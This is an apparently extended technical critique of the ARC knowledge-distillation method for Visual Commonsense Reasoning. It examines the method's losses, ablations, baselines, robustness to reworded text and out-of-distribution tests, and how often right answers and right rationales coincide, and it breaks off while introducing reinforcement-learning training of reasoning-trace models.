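Li and colleagues wanted to connect the answering model (Q→A) with the rationale model (QA→R), but they thought the words shared by right answers and right rationales would get in the way of a direct connection. Another, more practical obstacle, which they don't mention, is that one model scores four answers and the other scores four rationales, so neither can copy the other's probabilities.

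Their solution is QR→A, in which a model receives the picture, the question and the gold rationale and chooses the answer. In the restaurant example, the model would receive the rationale that [person2] is checking the time next to an empty chair and would choose among "[person1] is late for dinner", "the food is cold" and two other answers.

QR→A has the same four options as Q→A, so the answering model can learn to match the QR→A model's probabilities. QR→A also combines the same kinds of text as QA→R, so the rationale model can learn to match the QR→A model's internal features. Li and colleagues describe answering from the right rationale as the reverse of choosing a rationale for the right answer, and they expect both to need similar reasoning.

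The two tasks are less alike than this suggests. An answer can have several good rationales, and a rationale can fit several answers. For example, an empty chair might also mean that somebody has left early. Choosing a rationale is also much harder for R2C, which scores 67.2% on that task when given the gold answer, compared with 92.6% for choosing an answer when given the gold rationale.

### KD-A: matching the answer probabilities

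The first of ARC's two distillation modules, KD-A, trains the answering model to reproduce the teacher's probabilities for the four answers. It divides both models' logits by a temperature $T$ greater than 1 before applying softmax:

$$p^C_i=\frac{e^{z^C_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z^C_j/T}},\qquad p^A_i=\frac{e^{z^A_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z^A_j/T}}$$

The letter $C$ marks the teacher and $A$ the answering student. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's:

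$$L^A_{KD}=D_{KL}(p^C\,\|\,p^A)=\sum_i p^C_i\,\ln\frac{p^C_i}{p^A_i}$$

It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Here is a calculation for the restaurant question with invented logits and a temperature of 2.

| Answer | Teacher's logit | Student's logit | Teacher's probability | Student's probability | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [person1] is late (gold) | 4 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
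| The food is cold | 1 | 1.2 | 0.15 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| [person2] has lost a ring | 0 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.19 | −0.07 |
| The music is too loud | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 | −0.05 |

The contributions add up to about 0.215 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Without the temperature, the teacher's probabilities would be 0.92, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.02. Softening them makes it easier to see that the teacher gives cold food a higher probability than the other two wrong answers.

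To lower this loss, training raises the student's logit for the gold answer and lowers the other three. The logit for cold food is lowered most, because that is where the student's probability is furthest above the teacher's. The gold label alone would push all four logits in the same directions. KD-A adds to the gold label's signal when the teacher's prediction is uncertain, when it is wrong, or when it ranks the wrong answers differently from the student's.

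The student never receives the rationale. For each question it gets four numbers, which are the same whether the teacher chose "late" because of the empty chair or because "time" often goes with "late". The student can lower its loss by using any clue in the picture or question that favours "late", including the expensive watch from the earlier example.

### KD-R: matching the features

KD-R, the second module, connects the teacher to the rationale model. It compares the lists of numbers that each model passes to its final classifier. For each of the four rationales, it takes the dot product of the rationale model's features $h^R_i$ with the teacher's features for the gold answer, $h^C_+$:

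$$s_i=h^C_+\cdot h^R_i,\qquad L^R_{KD}=-\ln\frac{e^{s_+}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The plus sign marks the gold option. Older methods such as FitNet train a student to copy the teacher's features directly. KD-R requires only that the features for the gold rationale be more similar to the teacher's than the features for the three wrong rationales are. The dataset's labels identify the gold rationale.

Suppose the dot products are 3 for the gold rationale and 1, 1 and 0 for the others. The gold rationale gets 76% of the probability, and the loss is 0.28. If training doubled every number in the student's features, the dot products would double and the loss would fall to 0.04, but the ranking of the rationales would not change.

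Li and colleagues treat the teacher's features as more reliable than the rationale model's own. They argue that the gold rationale gives the teacher explicit evidence, while the rationale model tends to exploit words that answers and rationales share. But the teacher also receives both texts as input and could exploit the same words.

The formula also gives the rationale model an easier way to lower the loss, without learning whether the rationale supports the answer. The teacher computes its features from the picture, the question, the gold rationale and the gold answer. When the rationale model is given the gold rationale, it computes its features from the same material in a different order. For a wrong rationale, one of the texts is different. The rationale model can therefore match the teacher's features for the gold rationale by encoding which words were in the input in the same way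 the teacher does.

This is an inference from the design, and the published experiments neither confirm it nor rule it out. One could test it by replacing the teacher with a network that was never trained to answer questions but whose features still reflect the words it receives. If KD-R helped just as much with that network, the teacher's reasoning could not be the cause of the improvement.

### Training in two stages

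ARC mixes each distillation loss with the ordinary cross-entropy for the same task and adds the two results:

$$L_{Q\to A}=\alpha L^A_{KD}+(1-\alpha)L^A,\qquad L_{QA\to R}=\beta L^R_{KD}+(1-\beta)L^R$$

$$L=L_{Q\to A}+L_{QA\to R}$$

In the restaurant example, the student's ordinary cross-entropy is about 0.82, so with α at 0.4 the combined answering loss would be about 0.58. Li and colleagues searched for the best α and β between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.2. With β at 1, the rationale model's final classifier would get no direct training, because KD-R is computed on the features that enter it.

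Training has two stages:

1. The teacher learns QR→A from the gold answers until its loss stops falling.
2. The answering and rationale models train together on the combined loss. The teacher supplies probabilities and features but no longer changes.

The finished system doesn't include the teacher, and its rationale model still receives the gold answer, as in the standard setup.

Li and colleagues argue that ARC makes answering and explaining more cohesive because it predicts the answer and the rationale at the same time. It can do this only because the rationale model doesn't need the predicted answer first.

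The combined loss doesn't compare the two students with each other either. One student is trained to match the teacher's probabilities and the other to match its features, and they can do so in different ways. GIST, the attention method from the same research group, at least compares which objects the two models attend to.

### The gains in accuracy

All five models improved on the validation set when Li and colleagues added ARC.

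| Model | Q→A | QA→R | Q→AR | Gain in Q→AR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2C | 63.8 → 66.2 | 67.2 → 69.1 | 43.1 → 45.9 | 2.8 |
| CCN | 66.6 → 69.0 | 68.3 → 71.1 | 45.5 → 49.3 | 3.8 |
| TAB-VCR | 69.9 → 70.5 | 72.2 → 73.1 | 50.6 → 51.8 | 1.2 |
| VL-BERT | 72.6 → 72.8 | 74.0 → 74.7 | 54.0 → 54.5 | 0.5 |
| UNITER | 74.4 → 74.5 | 76.9 → 77.1 | 57.5 → 57.7 | 0.2 |

Test scores are also available for R2C, CCN and TAB-VCR, whose joint scores rose with ARC by 2.6, 3.6 and 1.6 points respectively. R2C improved on almost every type of question. It gained more on "where", "how" and "what" questions than on yes-or-no questions, although "how" questions were difficult both with and without ARC.

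The paper describes the gains for all five models as significant. This is hard to defend for UNITER, because its 0.2-point gain is about 53 of the 26,534 validation questions and the paper reports only one score per model. The search over α and β also allows up to 36 combinations, with six values for each weight, and picking the best of many runs on the validation set can produce a gain of this size by luck. Luck can't explain the larger gains for the older models, which also appear in the test scores, but the paper reports no test scores with ARC for VL-BERT or UNITER.

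All five models normally train answering and justification separately. If this separation were what held them back, the stronger models should benefit from coupling as well. Pre-training on captioned images may have already taught their answering and rationale models to use similar evidence. A simpler explanation is that ARC provides extra guidance in training, which helps weak models more than strong ones.

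### Which part produces the gain?

To separate the effects of the two modules, Li and colleagues added KD-R first and then KD-A.

| Model | Q→A | QA→R | Q→AR |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2C | 63.8 | 67.2 | 43.1 |
| R2C with KD-R | 65.3 | 68.7 | 45.1 |
| R2C with both | 66.2 | 69.1 | 45.9 |
| CCN | 66.6 | 68.3 | 45.5 |
| CCN with KD-R | 68.5 | 70.7 | 48.7 |
| CCN with both | 69.0 | 71.1 | 49.3 |
| TAB-VCR | 69.9 | 72.2 | 50.6 |
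| TAB-VCR with KD-R | 70.1 | 72.8 | 51.3 |
| TAB-VCR with both | 70.5 | 73.1 | 51.8 |

Most of the improvement in the joint score arrives with KD-R, which accounts for 2.0 of R2C's 2.8 points and 3.2 of CCN's 3.8.

KD-R alone improved accuracy on answers, which is puzzling because it compares the rationale model with the teacher and has no term for the answering model. R2C's accuracy rose by 1.5 points on both answers and rationales, and CCN's accuracy on answers rose by 1.9 points. Adding KD-A, which concerns only the answering model, had a smaller effect in the other direction, raising accuracy on rationales by 0.3 to 0.4 points in all three cases.

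If the two students are separate networks, a loss on one can't change the other. The equations treat them as separate, and the paper describes no parts that they have in common. If they do share an encoder or other components, the effects in both directions would make sense, but some of the gain might then come from sharing rather than distillation. Sharing can help by itself. In *Do Vision-Language Transformers Exhibit Visual Commonsense?*, a later paper from the same group, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) trained one model with a single set of parameters on both VCR tasks, and it did slightly better than two separate models. They suspected this was because the shared model had twice as much training data.

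Other explanations don't require shared parts. The ARC runs may have used different settings from the baseline runs, or the answering model may have varied between runs. R2C's baseline figures are identical to those in *From Recognition to Cognition* (2018), which suggests that Li and colleagues copied them instead of retraining R2C.

The ablation lacks the comparison that would help most, which is training both students together with α and β set to zero, so that only the teacher's influence is removed. The search range includes this combination, but the published results don't. The ablation also has no row for KD-A alone.

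### What does the teacher know?

The three teachers in the ablation chose the right answer for 92.6% (R2C), 92.9% (CCN) and 93.1% (TAB-VCR) of the validation questions. Li and colleagues see these scores as support for using QR→A as the bridge. The scores show that the teacher usually points the answering model to the right answer, but they don't show how the teacher finds it.

People scored 91% on the test questions without the rationale, so the teachers, which had it, haven't shown better understanding than people. Remarkably, adding the rationale, a single sentence, raises R2C's score by almost 29 points from 63.8%.

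Adversarial matching probably explains much of this jump. It selected wrong rationales to fit everything a model is given when choosing a rationale, but it selected wrong answers without considering the rationale, so they may not fit when a model is also given the rationale.

In the bank robbery example, the gold rationale mentions a bank vault. Only one of the four answers mentions a bank, and it is the correct one. A program given the rationale could choose the correct answer by matching this single word. The word helps little in choosing a rationale from the answer, because all four rationales have something to do with banks or robbers.

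The teacher may therefore be using the word overlap that ARC was meant to overcome, but in reverse. The three teachers' scores are consistent with this. Without the rationale, R2C is 6.1 points behind TAB-VCR on answers, but the two differ by only half a point as teachers. How well a model connects words to the picture seems to matter little once the rationale is in the input. This evidence is indirect, because a teacher that understood the scene would give the same answer. A bank vault is also a good reason to think that a robbery is under way. Training a teacher without the picture, or without the question, would show how much it depends on the text of the rationale.

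A teacher that is nearly always right also adds less to the gold labels, because its probabilities will often be close to them, especially on the training questions, whose answers it has already learned. KD-A might then work mainly by making the answering model less overconfident. One could test this by replacing the teacher's probabilities with fixed targets, such as 0.67 for every gold answer and 0.11 for each wrong one, which contain no information from the rationale. If accuracy rose by as much as it does with KD-A, the gain from KD-A would not come from the explanations.

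### Uncertain baselines

The size of CCN's gain depends on which baseline one accepts. The ARC paper lists CCN's accuracy on rationales as 70.5% in the test without the question, 70.6% in the test with reworded text and 68.3% in the main comparison. Li and colleagues use higher figures for CCN throughout their paper on GIST.

| CCN | Q→A, validation | QA→R, validation | Q→AR, validation | Q→A, test | QA→R, test | Q→AR, test |
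|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline in the ARC comparison | 66.6 | 68.3 | 45.5 | 67.2 | 68.2 | 46.1 |
| Baseline in the GIST paper | 67.4 | 70.6 | 47.7 | 68.5 | 70.5 | 48.4 |
| With ARC | 69.0 | 71.1 | 49.3 | 70.0 | 70.6 | 49.7 |

Against the higher baseline, ARC's gain in the joint validation score falls from 3.8 points to 1.6. On the test set, its gain in rationale accuracy falls from 2.4 points to 0.1, so nearly all of the remaining improvement is in answer accuracy.

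The lower baseline may still be the fairer one. If Li and colleagues retrained CCN and got 68.3%, whatever lowered that score presumably also affected the version with ARC, and comparing two runs from the same laboratory is sound practice. But the paper doesn't explain why the score is lower, and its main comparison uses the originally published scores for R2C.

Differences of this size are common in work on VCR. *Cognitive Visual Commonsense Reasoning Using Dynamic Working Memory* (2021) introduced the model DMVCR, with a joint score of 42.3%. The paper lists R2C at 39.1%, which makes DMVCR 3.2 points better, but the original R2C paper reported 43.1%, which would make DMVCR 0.8 points worse. Li and colleagues' 2023 study of vision-language transformers lists UNITER's joint score as 54.4% in one comparison and 57.5% in another, a difference about fifteen times the gain that ARC gave UNITER.

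### What "faithful" means in the ARC paper

Li and colleagues write that breaking the connection between answering and explaining makes earlier methods "less faithful on visual reasoning". They never define "faithful", but when discussing older question-answering systems, they call a model unfaithful if it predicts answers blindly from patterns linking questions to answers. A faithful model, in this sense, bases its choices on the scene instead of shortcuts in the text. The term therefore describes how a model reasons, not whether its rationales match that reasoning.

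Even for the looser sense, there is little evidence. Higher accuracy doesn't show that a model relies less on shortcuts, since better use of a shortcut also raises accuracy. Li and colleagues first tested for shortcuts directly by removing the question, and the performance of rationale models hardly fell. However, they report no such test for models trained with ARC. They did test ARC on reworded text, which gives some evidence of whether a model depends on exact wording.

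The paper also compares R2C with and without ARC on individual questions. In one case, R2C alone chose the right answer but a wrong rationale that repeated "[person1]" and "attractive" from the query. With ARC, it chose the gold rationale. This is consistent with ARC weakening the shortcut, but one chosen example can't show how often that happens.

In the second case, R2C without ARC picked the gold rationale after a wrong answer, which Li and colleagues attribute to its separate treatment of the two tasks. ARC does not remove this cause, because the rationale model is still given the gold answer. R2C with ARC still combines a wrong answer with the gold rationale on about 23% of the validation questions, a figure obtained by subtraction from the reported scores.

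The third case counts as a failure because ARC chose the right answer but not the gold rationale. Li and colleagues say the rationale it chose also explains the answer. If so, the case shows a weakness of the QA→R score, which gives no credit for a second good rationale.

In two further examples, more of the rationale model's attention falls on words in the question, such as "explosion" and "boss", when ARC is used. Li and colleagues interpret this as less reliance on the shortcut between answer and rationale. But a model can match words in a rationale with words in the question just as it can with words in the answer. The examples show only the rationale model's attention, so they don't show whether the answering model used the explosion or the boss to choose its answer.

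## Do coupled models generalise better, and do their answers and rationales agree more often?

ARC's accuracy gains were measured on VCR's own validation set. The films in that set don't appear in the training set, but workers from the same pool wrote the text for both under the same instructions. A model that has learned how these workers phrase things can therefore do well on the validation set without understanding much about the pictures. Li and colleagues argue that training the answering and rationale models separately makes them depend on familiar wording, and that coupling them should help.

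### Rewording the text

To test this, Li and colleagues used an online paraphrasing tool to replace some verbs and nouns in the validation set with synonyms. The question "What is [person4] getting ready to do?" became "What is [person4] getting prepared to do?" They then ran three models trained on the original wording.

They also tried a version in which BERT, which supplies the word representations, was first trained further on the reworded text. This training doesn't reveal which options are correct, but the reworded text in the paper is the validation text, so BERT had probably already seen the test sentences.

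| Model and task | Original text | Reworded | Reworded, with further language training |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2C, answers | 63.8 | 52.8 | 55.2 |
| CCN, answers | 66.8 | 52.6 | 55.3 |
| TAB-VCR, answers | 69.9 | 56.4 | 60.3 |
| R2C, rationales | 67.2 | 54.7 | 59.9 |
| CCN, rationales | 70.6 | 56.5 | 60.3 |
| TAB-VCR, rationales | 72.2 | 60.5 | 66.1 |

Without the further training, the models lost between 11 and 14 points. R2C lost 12.5 points on rationales, which is about three times what it lost when Zellers and colleagues removed its visual features, and more than twice the average loss when Ye and Kovashka swapped tags and pronouns.

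Some of this loss comes from the tool's mistakes. It turned the answer "He's about to start singing" into "He's around to begin singing", which isn't English. A model that scores this option lower is not necessarily fragile, since a person might hesitate over it too. Li and colleagues don't report how many sentences had such mistakes or how well people do on the reworded items, so we can't tell how much of the loss they caused.

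The test also provides little evidence about the shortcut that worried Li and colleagues most, matching words between the answer and the rationale. In their example, "getting ready" appears in both the question and the gold rationale, and the tool changed it to "getting prepared" in both, leaving the person tags unchanged. A model that only counted shared words would barely be affected. The test measures whether a model depends on particular words, which is a separate weakness.

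### Coupled models on reworded text

All three models did better on the reworded items with ARC than without it. To show whether they were also less fragile, the table gives the drop in each version's score, in percentage points, from the original text to the reworded items.

| Model and task | Fall without ARC | Fall with ARC | Fall without ARC, further language training | Fall with ARC, further language training |
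|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2C, answers | 11.0 | 9.8 | 8.6 | 6.9 |
| CCN, answers | 14.0 | 13.5 | 11.3 | 9.5 |
| TAB-VCR, answers | 13.5 | 12.7 | 9.6 | 8.1 |
| R2C, rationales | 12.5 | 11.9 | 7.3 | 6.2 |
| CCN, rationales | 11.8 | 13.9 | 8.0 | 5.6 |
| TAB-VCR, rationales | 11.7 | 11.8 | 6.1 | 5.7 |

Without further language training, ARC makes the falls on answers about one point smaller. On rationales, it makes little difference for R2C and TAB-VCR, while CCN falls further with ARC than without it. The CCN result depends on which of its conflicting baselines one uses. CCN's falls above start from 68.3%, but from 70.6%, it falls by almost the same amount with ARC (13.9 points) as without it (14.1).

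Coupling looks better after further language training. All six falls are then smaller with ARC, by 0.4 to 2.4 points. ARC's gain in the joint score on reworded items also rises, from 3.3 to 4.1 points for R2C, from 2.2 to 5.7 for CCN and from 1.1 to 2.3 for TAB-VCR. ARC seems to combine well with a language model that has already adapted to the new wording. But each fall is the difference between a score on the original text without the extra training and a score on the reworded text with it. If the extra training also changed scores on the original text, the true falls would be different.

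Coupling models with ARC raises their accuracy more than it reduces their fragility to rewording. R2C with ARC is 1.9 points ahead on rationales with the original text and 2.5 points ahead with the reworded text. For TAB-VCR, the lead is 0.9 points before rewording and 0.8 after. Most of the advantage was therefore there before the rewording. Li and colleagues conclude that ARC generalises better, which is right in the sense that a user who cares only about accuracy on reworded questions should prefer the coupled version.

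### Items without shared words

*Causal Debiasing for Visual Commonsense Reasoning* selects items where shortcuts should fail, rather than rewriting the text. It distinguishes co-occurrence bias, where the correct answer mentions things that also appear in the question or the picture, from statistical bias, where certain words are common in the correct answers to a certain kind of question.

The paper first checks whether these biases affect R2C. On items whose questions and answers share words, R2C picked 36.9% of answers and 44.4% of rationales correctly, compared with 31.3% and 30.9% on items without shared words. The gap is more than twice as large for rationales, which fits the earlier evidence that rationale models gain more from matching text. Statistical bias made much less difference, with R2C scoring 29.6% on answers with common words and 27.9% on answers with rare ones.

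The researchers then built a test set called VCR-OOD-QA. OOD stands for "out of distribution", meaning the test items differ systematically from ordinary ones.

1. They removed every item whose question shares words with the correct answer, or whose question and answer share words with the correct rationale.
2. They grouped the remaining questions by verb and counted the verbs and nouns in each group's correct answers.
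3. They ranked these words by frequency and split each group's items at the middle word, into those with common answer words and those with rare ones.
4. They kept only a random selection of the items with common words, so that guessing a common word would no longer pay.

This left 1,045 validation items. A second set, VCR-OOD-VA, has 1,687 items and was made the same way, except that items were grouped by the objects in the picture instead of the verb in the question.

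The researchers trained and tested five existing models on the new data. They also added their own debiasing method to two of them.

| Model | VCR, Q→AR | VCR-OOD-QA, Q→A | VCR-OOD-QA, QA→R | VCR-OOD-QA, Q→AR | VCR-OOD-VA, Q→AR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2C | 43.1 | 30.3 | 31.0 | 9.7 | 10.8 |
| HGL | 49.1 | 36.3 | 36.7 | 14.7 | 17.4 |
| MCC | 52.9 | 40.4 | 34.4 | 14.0 | 18.5 |
| ARC | 51.8 | 33.6 | 37.8 | 14.7 | 15.5 |
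| MSGT | 53.3 | 37.7 | 38.1 | 15.7 | 16.6 |
| R2C, debiased | not reported | 34.4 | 37.2 | 13.7 | 15.0 |
| MSGT, debiased | 52.2 | 42.2 | 40.3 | 18.4 | 19.2 |

The falls are enormous. R2C's joint score on VCR-OOD-QA is only about three and a half points above random guessing.

But the models also trained on far less data for VCR-OOD, only 10,000 items, which is less than 5% of the usual number. Zellers and colleagues found that cutting BERT's training set to about this size lowered its accuracy on ordinary test items by 14 points for answers and 13 for rationales. R2C lost 33.5 and 36.2 points on VCR-OOD. If the smaller training set hurt R2C about as much as it hurt BERT, it would account for somewhat less than half of the fall. Training on 10,000 ordinary items and testing on both ordinary and filtered ones would separate the effect of the smaller training set from that of the filtered test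 items.

These results don't show whether coupling helps either. The paper's ARC scores on ordinary VCR match those of TAB-VCR with ARC, so the natural comparison would be TAB-VCR without ARC, which isn't in the table. ARC has no obvious advantage over the models that are listed. It ties with HGL on VCR-OOD-QA and does worse on VCR-OOD-VA, although it is 2.7 points ahead of HGL on ordinary items.

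### Backdoor adjustment

The debiasing method comes from the theory of causal inference. Suppose a pattern in the dataset affects both the features that a model extracts from an item and the answer that is correct. Such a common cause is a *confounder*, and it can make the features predict the answer even when they contain nothing that would justify it. An ordinary model's prediction includes this effect:

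$$P(A \mid M) = \sum_{c} P(A \mid M, c)\,P(c \mid M)$$

Here $A$ is the answer, $M$ stands for the combined features of picture and text, and $c$ runs over the possible values of the confounder. *Backdoor adjustment* replaces the last term with the confounder's overall frequency:

$$P(A \mid do(M)) = \sum_{c} P(A \mid M, c)\,P(c)$$

The notation $do(M)$ means that we imagine setting the features ourselves, so that they no longer reveal anything about the confounder.

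In an invented example, a model gives an option a probability of 90% if a certain pattern is present and 30% if it isn't. The features of this item usually occur with the pattern, so $P(c \mid M)$ is 80%, and the ordinary prediction is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78%. If the pattern occurs in half of all items, the adjusted prediction is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60%. The adjustment removes the 18 percentage points that came from the features' association with the pattern.

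The researchers can't list every pattern in VCR, so they instead use 1,000 correct answers drawn at random from the training set. They convert these answers to lists of numbers with BERT and store them in a dictionary. For each item, the model computes a weighted average of the dictionary's entries and adds it to the item's features before making its choice. Answering and justification have separate dictionaries.

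This does not follow the formula closely. The model calculates the weights from each item's features, so they vary between items, whereas $P(c)$ is supposed to be the same for all of them. It is also unclear why a random collection of correct answers should represent patterns such as shared words. In practice, the method seems more like giving the model sample answers as reference material, which may well be useful for other reasons.

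A second component is meant to make the model use the picture. It pairs each question with a random picture from the same training batch and adds a second loss for these mismatched pairs, weighted by λ. As printed, this loss falls when the model still picks the correct answer with the wrong picture, which would encourage the model to ignore pictures. Either the formula contains a mistake or the labels for mismatched pairs differ from the usual ones in a way the paper doesn't explain.

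Using both components raised MSGT's joint score by 2.7 points on VCR-OOD-QA and 2.6 on VCR-OOD-VA. The dictionary alone added only 0.7 and 0.2 points, or about seven items in one set and three in the other. The researchers chose λ separately for each score, using the same items on which they report results. MSGT's debiased scores of 42.2% on answers and 40.3% on rationales come from runs with different values of λ. On ordinary VCR, debiasing lowered MSGT's score by 1.1 points.

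R2C gained more, about four points on each set. Whatever caused these gains, a model can evidently improve on unfamiliar items without any link between its answers and rationales. There is no fair comparison yet to show whether coupling them would do as well.

### How often should two right choices coincide?

Coupling is supposed to make answers and rationales more consistent. We can use the published scores to check one kind of consistency, joint correctness, which is how often a system gets both right or both wrong on the same item.

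If getting the answer right had no bearing on getting the rationale right, the joint score would be the product of the two accuracies. R2C picks 63.8% of answers and 67.2% of rationales correctly, which gives a product of 42.9%, and its reported joint score is 43.1%. With ARC, the accuracies are 66.2% and 69.1%, the product is 45.7%, and the reported joint score is 45.9%.

The next table extends this to the other models. The expected scores are newly calculated from the published validation results and don't appear in Li and colleagues' papers on ARC or GIST. GIST trains both models to attend to the same objects, and its rows in the table use the dot-product version.

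| Model and method | Uncoupled, expected | Uncoupled, reported | Coupled, expected | Coupled, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2C, ARC | 42.9 | 43.1 | 45.7 | 45.9 |
| CCN, ARC | 45.5 | 45.5 | 49.1 | 49.3 |
| TAB-VCR, ARC | 50.5 | 50.6 | 51.5 | 51.8 |
| VL-BERT, ARC | 53.7 | 54.0 | 54.4 | 54.5 |
| UNITER, ARC | 57.2 | 57.5 | 57.4 | 57.7 |
| Simple attention, GIST | 48.7 | 48.9 | 51.1 | 51.4 |
| VL-BERT, GIST | 53.7 | 54.0 | 54.6 | 54.9 |
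| UNITER, GIST | 57.2 | 57.5 | 57.7 | 58.0 |
| VILLA, GIST | 59.3 | 59.5 | 60.0 | 60.2 |

No reported score is more than about 0.3 points above the expected one. The papers round their figures to one decimal place, which can shift each difference by about 0.12 points. With 26,534 questions, chance could also produce a difference of 0.2 or 0.3 points even if answers and rationales were unrelated. Since nearly all the differences are positive, there may be a weak link between the two, but it is no stronger in the coupled models.

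R2C's answers and rationales could have been more strongly linked. Given its accuracy on each, its joint score could be anywhere from 31.0%, if its errors overlapped as little as possible, to 63.8%, if every right answer came with the right rationale. The actual score is almost exactly what it would be if the two choices were unrelated.

Improving the answering model and the rationale model separately, by the same amounts, would therefore have raised the joint score almost as much. ARC's five joint gains add up to 8.5 points, and the products of the two accuracies alone predict 8.4. For GIST the totals are 4.6 and 4.4.

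### After right and wrong answers

On the test set, R2C picked the correct rationale almost equally often after right and wrong answers. The pattern is similar on the validation set, where it did so 67.6% of the time after right answers and (67.2 − 43.1) / (100 − 63.8), or 66.6%, after wrong ones. With ARC, the two figures are 69.3% and 68.6%. The gap seems to shrink from 1.0 to 0.7 points, but rounding can change it by about half a point, so it may not have shrunk.

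In a 2023 study of vision-language transformers, Li and colleagues found that the chosen rationale was right for about three quarters of the questions answered correctly and about three quarters of those answered wrongly. They suspect this happens because the rationale model receives the gold answer and matches words to it. But receiving the gold answer is enough to explain the pattern, whether the model matches words or reasons well.

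Using the picture doesn't seem to strengthen the link between a model's answer and rationale choices. It should if pictures that are hard to make out caused mistakes in both. UNITER's joint score is 0.3 points above the product of its answer and rationale accuracies with the picture, and 0.1 points above it when Li and colleagues removed the picture (41.0% against 40.9%). R2C's difference is 0.2 points both with and without its visual features, using the scores in *From Recognition to Cognition*.

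The reworded items do show the effect of shared difficulty, with joint scores 0.3 to 0.9 points above the products, both with and without ARC. This is probably because both tasks take the question as input, so a garbled question can spoil the answer and the rationale together. This kind of agreement is not a sign of better reasoning.

A weak overall link between correct answers and correct rationales can also hide a stronger one within certain types of question. Suppose answer accuracy is 80% and rationale accuracy is 60% on half the questions, and the reverse on the other half. If the choices were unrelated within each half, the joint score would be 48%, but the product of the overall accuracies is 49%. A joint score of 49% would therefore look like independence, even though it is one point above the 48% expected from unrelated choices. Publishing the results item by item would show whether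 this is happening.

Large vision-language models show the same pattern. On the validation set, the smaller version of *GPT4RoI* has an expected joint score of 78.3% and a reported score of 78.6%. For *Omni-RGPT*, the scores are 79.7% and 79.9%. In its rationale prompt, *GPT4RoI* is given the dataset's correct answer and asked for "the rationale for this decision", even though the model may have chosen a different answer.

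The human joint score is also close to the product of the separate scores. People scored 91% on answers and 93% on rationales, which multiply to 84.6%, and their joint score was 85.0%, with different workers choosing the answers and the rationales. It would be strange to conclude from this that people's reasons are unrelated to their answers, so we should be careful about drawing that conclusion for models.

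### Giving the rationale model the system's own answer

Ayyubi and colleagues built systems with a stronger link, in which the rationale model receives a blend or a sample of the answering model's choices. The table shows the same calculation for their results.

| System | Expected Q→AR | Reported Q→AR | Rationales right after right answers | Rationales right after wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
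| R2C, always given the gold answer | 42.9 | 43.1 | 67.6 | 66.6 |
| Softmax weighting | 39.3 | 39.8 | 62.4 | 60.3 |
| Gumbel-softmax | 39.4 | 40.3 | 62.4 | 58.6 |
| Sampling | 30.4 | 34.4 | 60.1 | 43.9 |
| Separate models, gold answer 75% of the time | 36.0 | 38.2 | 59.9 | 50.3 |

Sampling has by far the strongest link between answers and rationales of the three coupled systems. This makes sense, because only its rationale model sometimes receives none of the gold answer. But the link comes from the rationale model doing badly after wrong answers rather than well after right ones. Sampling has the most agreement between answers and rationales but also the lowest joint score of the five systems, so more agreement of this kind isn't necessarily an improvement.

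The reported joint score in the last row, 38.2%, is higher than expected. If the random answers that this baseline's rationale model sometimes received were independent of the answering model's mistakes, the score should be about 36%. The difference of more than two points is far too large for rounding or chance, and the paper doesn't explain it. Perhaps the joint score comes from a different run, or the random answers were not independent of the mistakes.

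Whatever the cause, this result undermines one argument for coupling, that it makes right answers and right rationales coincide more often. Gumbel-softmax's joint score exceeds the product by only 0.9 points, compared with 2.2 for the uncoupled baseline. It beats the baseline because it is more accurate on the two tasks, and there is no sign that the gradients between its models increased this overlap.

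### A dataset with a stronger link

Results on Causal-VidQA, a set of questions about video clips, show that large models don't always behave as they do on VCR. Some of its questions are about what will happen next or what would have happened in other circumstances, and for these a model must choose both an answer and a reason. The figures below come from applying the same calculation to the scores in *Omni-RGPT* for the smaller version of that model.

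| Type of question | Answers | Reasons | Expected joint score | Reported joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What will happen next | 84.2 | 85.4 | 71.9 | 76.9 |
| What would have happened otherwise | 74.7 | 74.0 | 55.3 | 64.3 |

For the first type, the model picks the right reason 91% of the time after a right answer and 54% after a wrong one. For the second type, the figures are 86% and 38%. The paper takes the model's high joint scores as evidence that it can justify its choices coherently. The same reading would be unwarranted on VCR, but here right answers and right reasons are at least linked.

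The link could still have several causes. If the model chooses a reason without being given the correct answer, a single misinterpretation of the video could make both choices wrong. The paper doesn't say whether the input includes the correct answer. Some clips may also be much harder than others. VGT, an older system without a large language model, has a similar excess of seven points on the first type of question, so the link is not unique to *Omni-RGPT* and may come largely from the dataset.

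### Joint correctness and faithfulness

In the VCR results, the rationale model explains the gold answer even when the system chose a wrong one. So although the rationales are right equally often whatever the system answered, this doesn't prove that they are unfaithful.

A strong link wouldn't show faithfulness either. Two unrelated models would have one if both failed on dark pictures, or if both relied on the same kind of word overlap and found it in only some items. As long as QA→R includes the gold answer, joint correctness can't show whether a system is faithful or unfaithful. A useful test would have to give the rationale model the answer the system actually chose, even when it was wrong, and offer rationales that fit that answer.

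## Do models that write out their reasoning before answering avoid the split?

Current vision-language models don't need a separate model for rationales. One network receives the picture and the question, writes a reasoning trace, and then writes its answer. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token can depend on everything before it. For a picture and question $x$, the probability of a trace $t$ followed by an answer $a$ is therefore

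$$P(t, a \mid x) = P(t \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, t)$$

This design removes two obstacles in VCR. The model explains its own answer instead of the gold one, and the reasoning comes first, so it can affect the answer. In the restaurant example, the model might write that [person2] is checking the time next to an empty chair, then answer that [person1] is late.

But the last term contains $x$ as well as $t$, because the network still has the picture and the question when it answers. It could answer "late" because of the expensive watch, whatever reasoning it has just written. Training largely determines whether the answer depends on the trace.

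### Rewarding only the answer

Developers usually train these models in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate written traces, often from a larger model. In reinforcement learning, it answers each question several times, and training makes the more successful responses more likely. A common algorithm for the second stage is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which turns the reward $r_i$ of each response into an advantage:

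$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

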